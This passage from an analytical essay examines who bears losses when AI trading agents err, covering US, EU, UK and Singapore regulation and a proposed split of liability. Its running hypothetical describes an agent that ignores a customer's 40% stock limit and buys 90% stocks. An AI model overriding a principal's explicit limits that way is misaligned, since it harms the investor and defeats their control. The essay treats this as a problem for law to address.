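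Under their contracts, the companies expect customers to check different things. Someone with a job can realistically check a set of rules once, as at Public or SoFi, but checking every order, as at Webull, requires the customer to be present for each trade. Robinhood expects customers to make sure the agent operates as intended, but it also warns that the agent may be difficult to monitor.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) wouldn't cover a loss from an agent's mistake, because it doesn't cover falling prices or bad advice. It protects customers when a US broker fails and their assets are missing, up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. Suppose an agent spends $20,000 on shares that then fall to $5,000. SIPC pays nothing while the broker is healthy, since the customer still has every share. If the broker fails and the shares are missing, SIPC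 tries to restore them.

US securities law limits these disclaimers by voiding any contract term in which a customer waives a broker's duty to comply with that law. A broker can therefore assign the risk of an agent's mistakes to the customer only where the law does not require the broker to prevent or compensate for them.

### American duties and the outside agent

Brokers and investment advisers have different duties. Under Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, a broker that recommends a trade or strategy to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. It must consider the customer's finances and goals and address its own conflicts of interest. The duty applies to recommendations, so a broker that only carries out a customer's order doesn't have to judge whether the order is wise.

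An investment adviser is in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Advisers have a fiduciary duty throughout the relationship, so their duty is usually stricter than a broker's.

Brokers must also supervise their own business. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) explains that a firm's duties of supervision and record-keeping change materially once its AI can act as well as write. A separate rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors. The rule also covers orders from a customer's agent, but it mainly protects the broker and the market, so it would allow an order for $18,000 of stocks from a $20,000 account.

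These duties fit an agent that the broker supplies. When Robinhood's own agent suggests a share inside the app, that seems to be a recommendation. Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, said in May that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

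The principle is much less clear when the customer brings an outside agent. The broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model, and the customer connects them. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) asks who has deployed the tool in that case. The broker can argue that it recommended nothing. The AI company can argue that it sells a general-purpose assistant and isn't in the business of advising about securities, although a customer who pays for the assistant and gets personal investment advice from it might disagree. If both arguments succeed, nobody owes the customer the duties that would apply to a human adviser.

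Lawyers at Husch Blackwell think the SEC may settle such questions case by case through enforcement, possibly with years of litigation. They also point to a problem with rules that depend on intent. *Spoofing*, for example, means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it executes. If an agent places and cancels orders this way and no person planned it, it is unclear who had the intention. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies to their use of AI, but it did not resolve this question.

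### What American regulators and Congress have done

FINRA has moved furthest, but mostly through advice. In a post of 27 January 2026, Ruppert warned that agents may misuse sensitive data, that general-purpose agents may lack specialist knowledge, and that decisions made over many steps can be hard to trace. The post created no new requirements. FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral, so they apply to a firm's AI as they do to its other tools.

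FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, went further. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists its suggested practices, which include detailed logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. An investment agent can't work without access to trading, so a firm that followed this advice for its own agents would give them less power than some brokers give their customers' agents. The report is guidance for brokers, and FINRA has no direct authority over AI companies that aren't members.

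In 2023 the SEC proposed a more demanding rule that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology they use to guide investors. The agency withdrew it in June 2025. Coinbase's Advisor service has this kind of conflict. According to DIGIT, it may recommend products from other Coinbase companies, which can earn fees when customers follow the advice. The 2023 rule would probably have done little about outside agents, because it covered technology that firms themselves use.

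On 23 June 2026, Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about trading agents (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026; *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). They asked whether a broker has fewer duties when a customer chooses an outside agent, and when an AI developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required controls such as position limits and logs, and whether it needs new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit the 2023 proposal.

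The letter to the SEC, from members of the minority party, asked for answers by 31 July. elmerdata.ai found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have replied privately, and it did not have to answer a request from minority-party members.

The SEC appears to prefer existing law and informal discussion. In February Brian Daly, who heads its investment management division, invited firms to propose uses of AI but previewed no new rules (Tunstall, 2026, *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*). He called the liability problems of a fund's own AI agent "solvable". The SEC's examiners will also carry out new reviews of brokers under Regulation Best Interest in the coming year (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

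Pressure from Congress will probably increase in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Maxine Waters, who hopes to lead the House Financial Services Committee, said in American Banker's *Q&A* (2026) that oversight would be its main task and named AI and asset managers among her interests. Her challenger, Sean Casten, signed the Foster–Sherman letter. A committee majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas, so it would be harder for the SEC to leave the same 13 questions unanswered. New laws are less likely because Democrats lack the votes to override a presidential veto.

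Members of Congress have drafted two relevant bills, neither of which is law. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents that must act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would set the standards. 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) adds that users could grant or withdraw an agent's permission to act, and that platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers would have to let users choose at least one approved agent. Robinhood has too few customers to be covered by that requirement. In October, a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

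### The EU, the UK and Singapore

In the EU, a firm that manages a client's portfolio must assess suitability, whether people or software choose the trades. ESMA said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. A customer who uses an outside agent has less protection. A broker can execute a customer's order for ordinary shares without checking whether they suit the customer. For complex products such as options, the broker must test the customer's knowledge and experience, but this reveals little about the agent choosing the trades.

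Existing rules on algorithmic trading could also cover some agents, as the lawyer Christiana Aristidou points out in Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. In the EU, these rules require testing, order limits and a way to cancel all orders at once. But they apply to investment firms, not to private customers who run an agent at home.

Two newer EU laws also leave gaps. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investing. A new directive makes producers liable for defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, even if they weren't negligent. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer couldn't use it to recover money lost because an agent bought the wrong shares.

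British law gives the broker a broader duty. Since 2023 the Consumer Duty has required financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, even when they give no advice. A customer could argue that a broker which connects outside agents without offering a spending cap has ignored an obvious danger. The duty allows customers to accept risks they understand, so the broker could reply that this customer did so. Unlike SIPC, the UK's compensation scheme can also pay for bad advice from an authorised firm that has failed, but an outside AI company usually isn't authorised.

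Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, describes a possible "know your agent" framework from a paper co-written by the head of innovation at the UK's financial regulator. Under it, a firm would record who the agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer documented that authority, what it has done and who is liable. The paper concerned payments, and the framework isn't a rule, but it would help with investment agents because the firm would have to write down the authority that today exists mainly in the customer's prompt.

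Singapore relies more on guidance. Its guidelines for automated investment advisers make the firm's board and senior managers responsible for the algorithms. In November 2025 its central bank proposed wider guidelines on AI risks at financial institutions, including risks from AI agents. A voluntary government framework from January 2026 recommends restricting what agents can do and making particular people accountable for them. None of these makes clear who pays when a customer connects an agent from a company that isn't a financial institution.

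### Who should pay

Suppose the disobedient agent puts $18,000 into stocks, which then fall 20%. The account loses $3,600, but it would have lost $1,600 if the agent had kept to 40% in stocks. The investor accepted the risk of losing that $1,600 by choosing to hold stocks, so the dispute is about the other $2,000.

The argument for leaving the loss with the investor is that the investor chose the agent, decided how much to deposit and would have kept the extra profit if stocks had risen. If someone else always paid for losses, investors would have less reason to choose agents carefully. But an investor can't inspect a model or test it on a thousand portfolios, and watching every trade would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Investors can limit how much they deposit, which is a good reason for them to bear some of the risk, but not all of it.

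The broker is the last party that can stop an order. It can apply a limit to every account at little cost, and it often earns money from the trades. But it doesn't always know the reason for an order, and many customers do want 90% in stocks. A broker that was liable for every agent's error might therefore refuse such orders or ban outside agents. Some customers would then give their passwords to unofficial software, which would be more dangerous. FINRA already warns investors about such services in *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities*. Letting customers register their limits with the broker would solve most of this problem, because a broker that knows about the 40% limit has no good excuse for executing an order that breaks it.

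The model's developer is best placed to find and fix a fault that affects every customer. Fenwick's *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto* mentions negligence and product liability as possible claims against companies that offer agents, but in the United States such claims often fail when the only harm is financial. Developers can also object that others control much of what goes wrong. Lobstar Wilde's error came from a software crash, lost records and a wallet without a cap, and a better model might not have prevented it. A developer that charges $20 a month may not know whether its model is managing $500 or $5 million.

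Cost is a weaker objection to compensating investors when an agent's errors are independent. If 1% of accounts have a $2,000 error each year and half of those errors make money, compensating the others costs an average of $10 per account a year. A developer or broker could add this to its price. But a faulty update could cause the same error in 70,000 accounts on one day. If they all lost $2,000, the bill would be $140 million, which could bankrupt a small developer. A promise to compensate is therefore worth little without insurance or capital behind it.

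It makes more sense to divide responsibility by the cause of the loss than to assign it all to one party. The investor should bear market losses and the results of a bad instruction. The broker should pay when it fails to enforce a limit that the customer registered. The developer should pay when its agent departs from a clear instruction in a way that reasonable testing would have revealed. In the example, the broker would owe the $2,000 if it had accepted the 40% limit; otherwise, the investor would have a claim against the developer. To prove that claim, the investor would need records of the instruction and what the agent did with it, so the law should also decide who must keep them.
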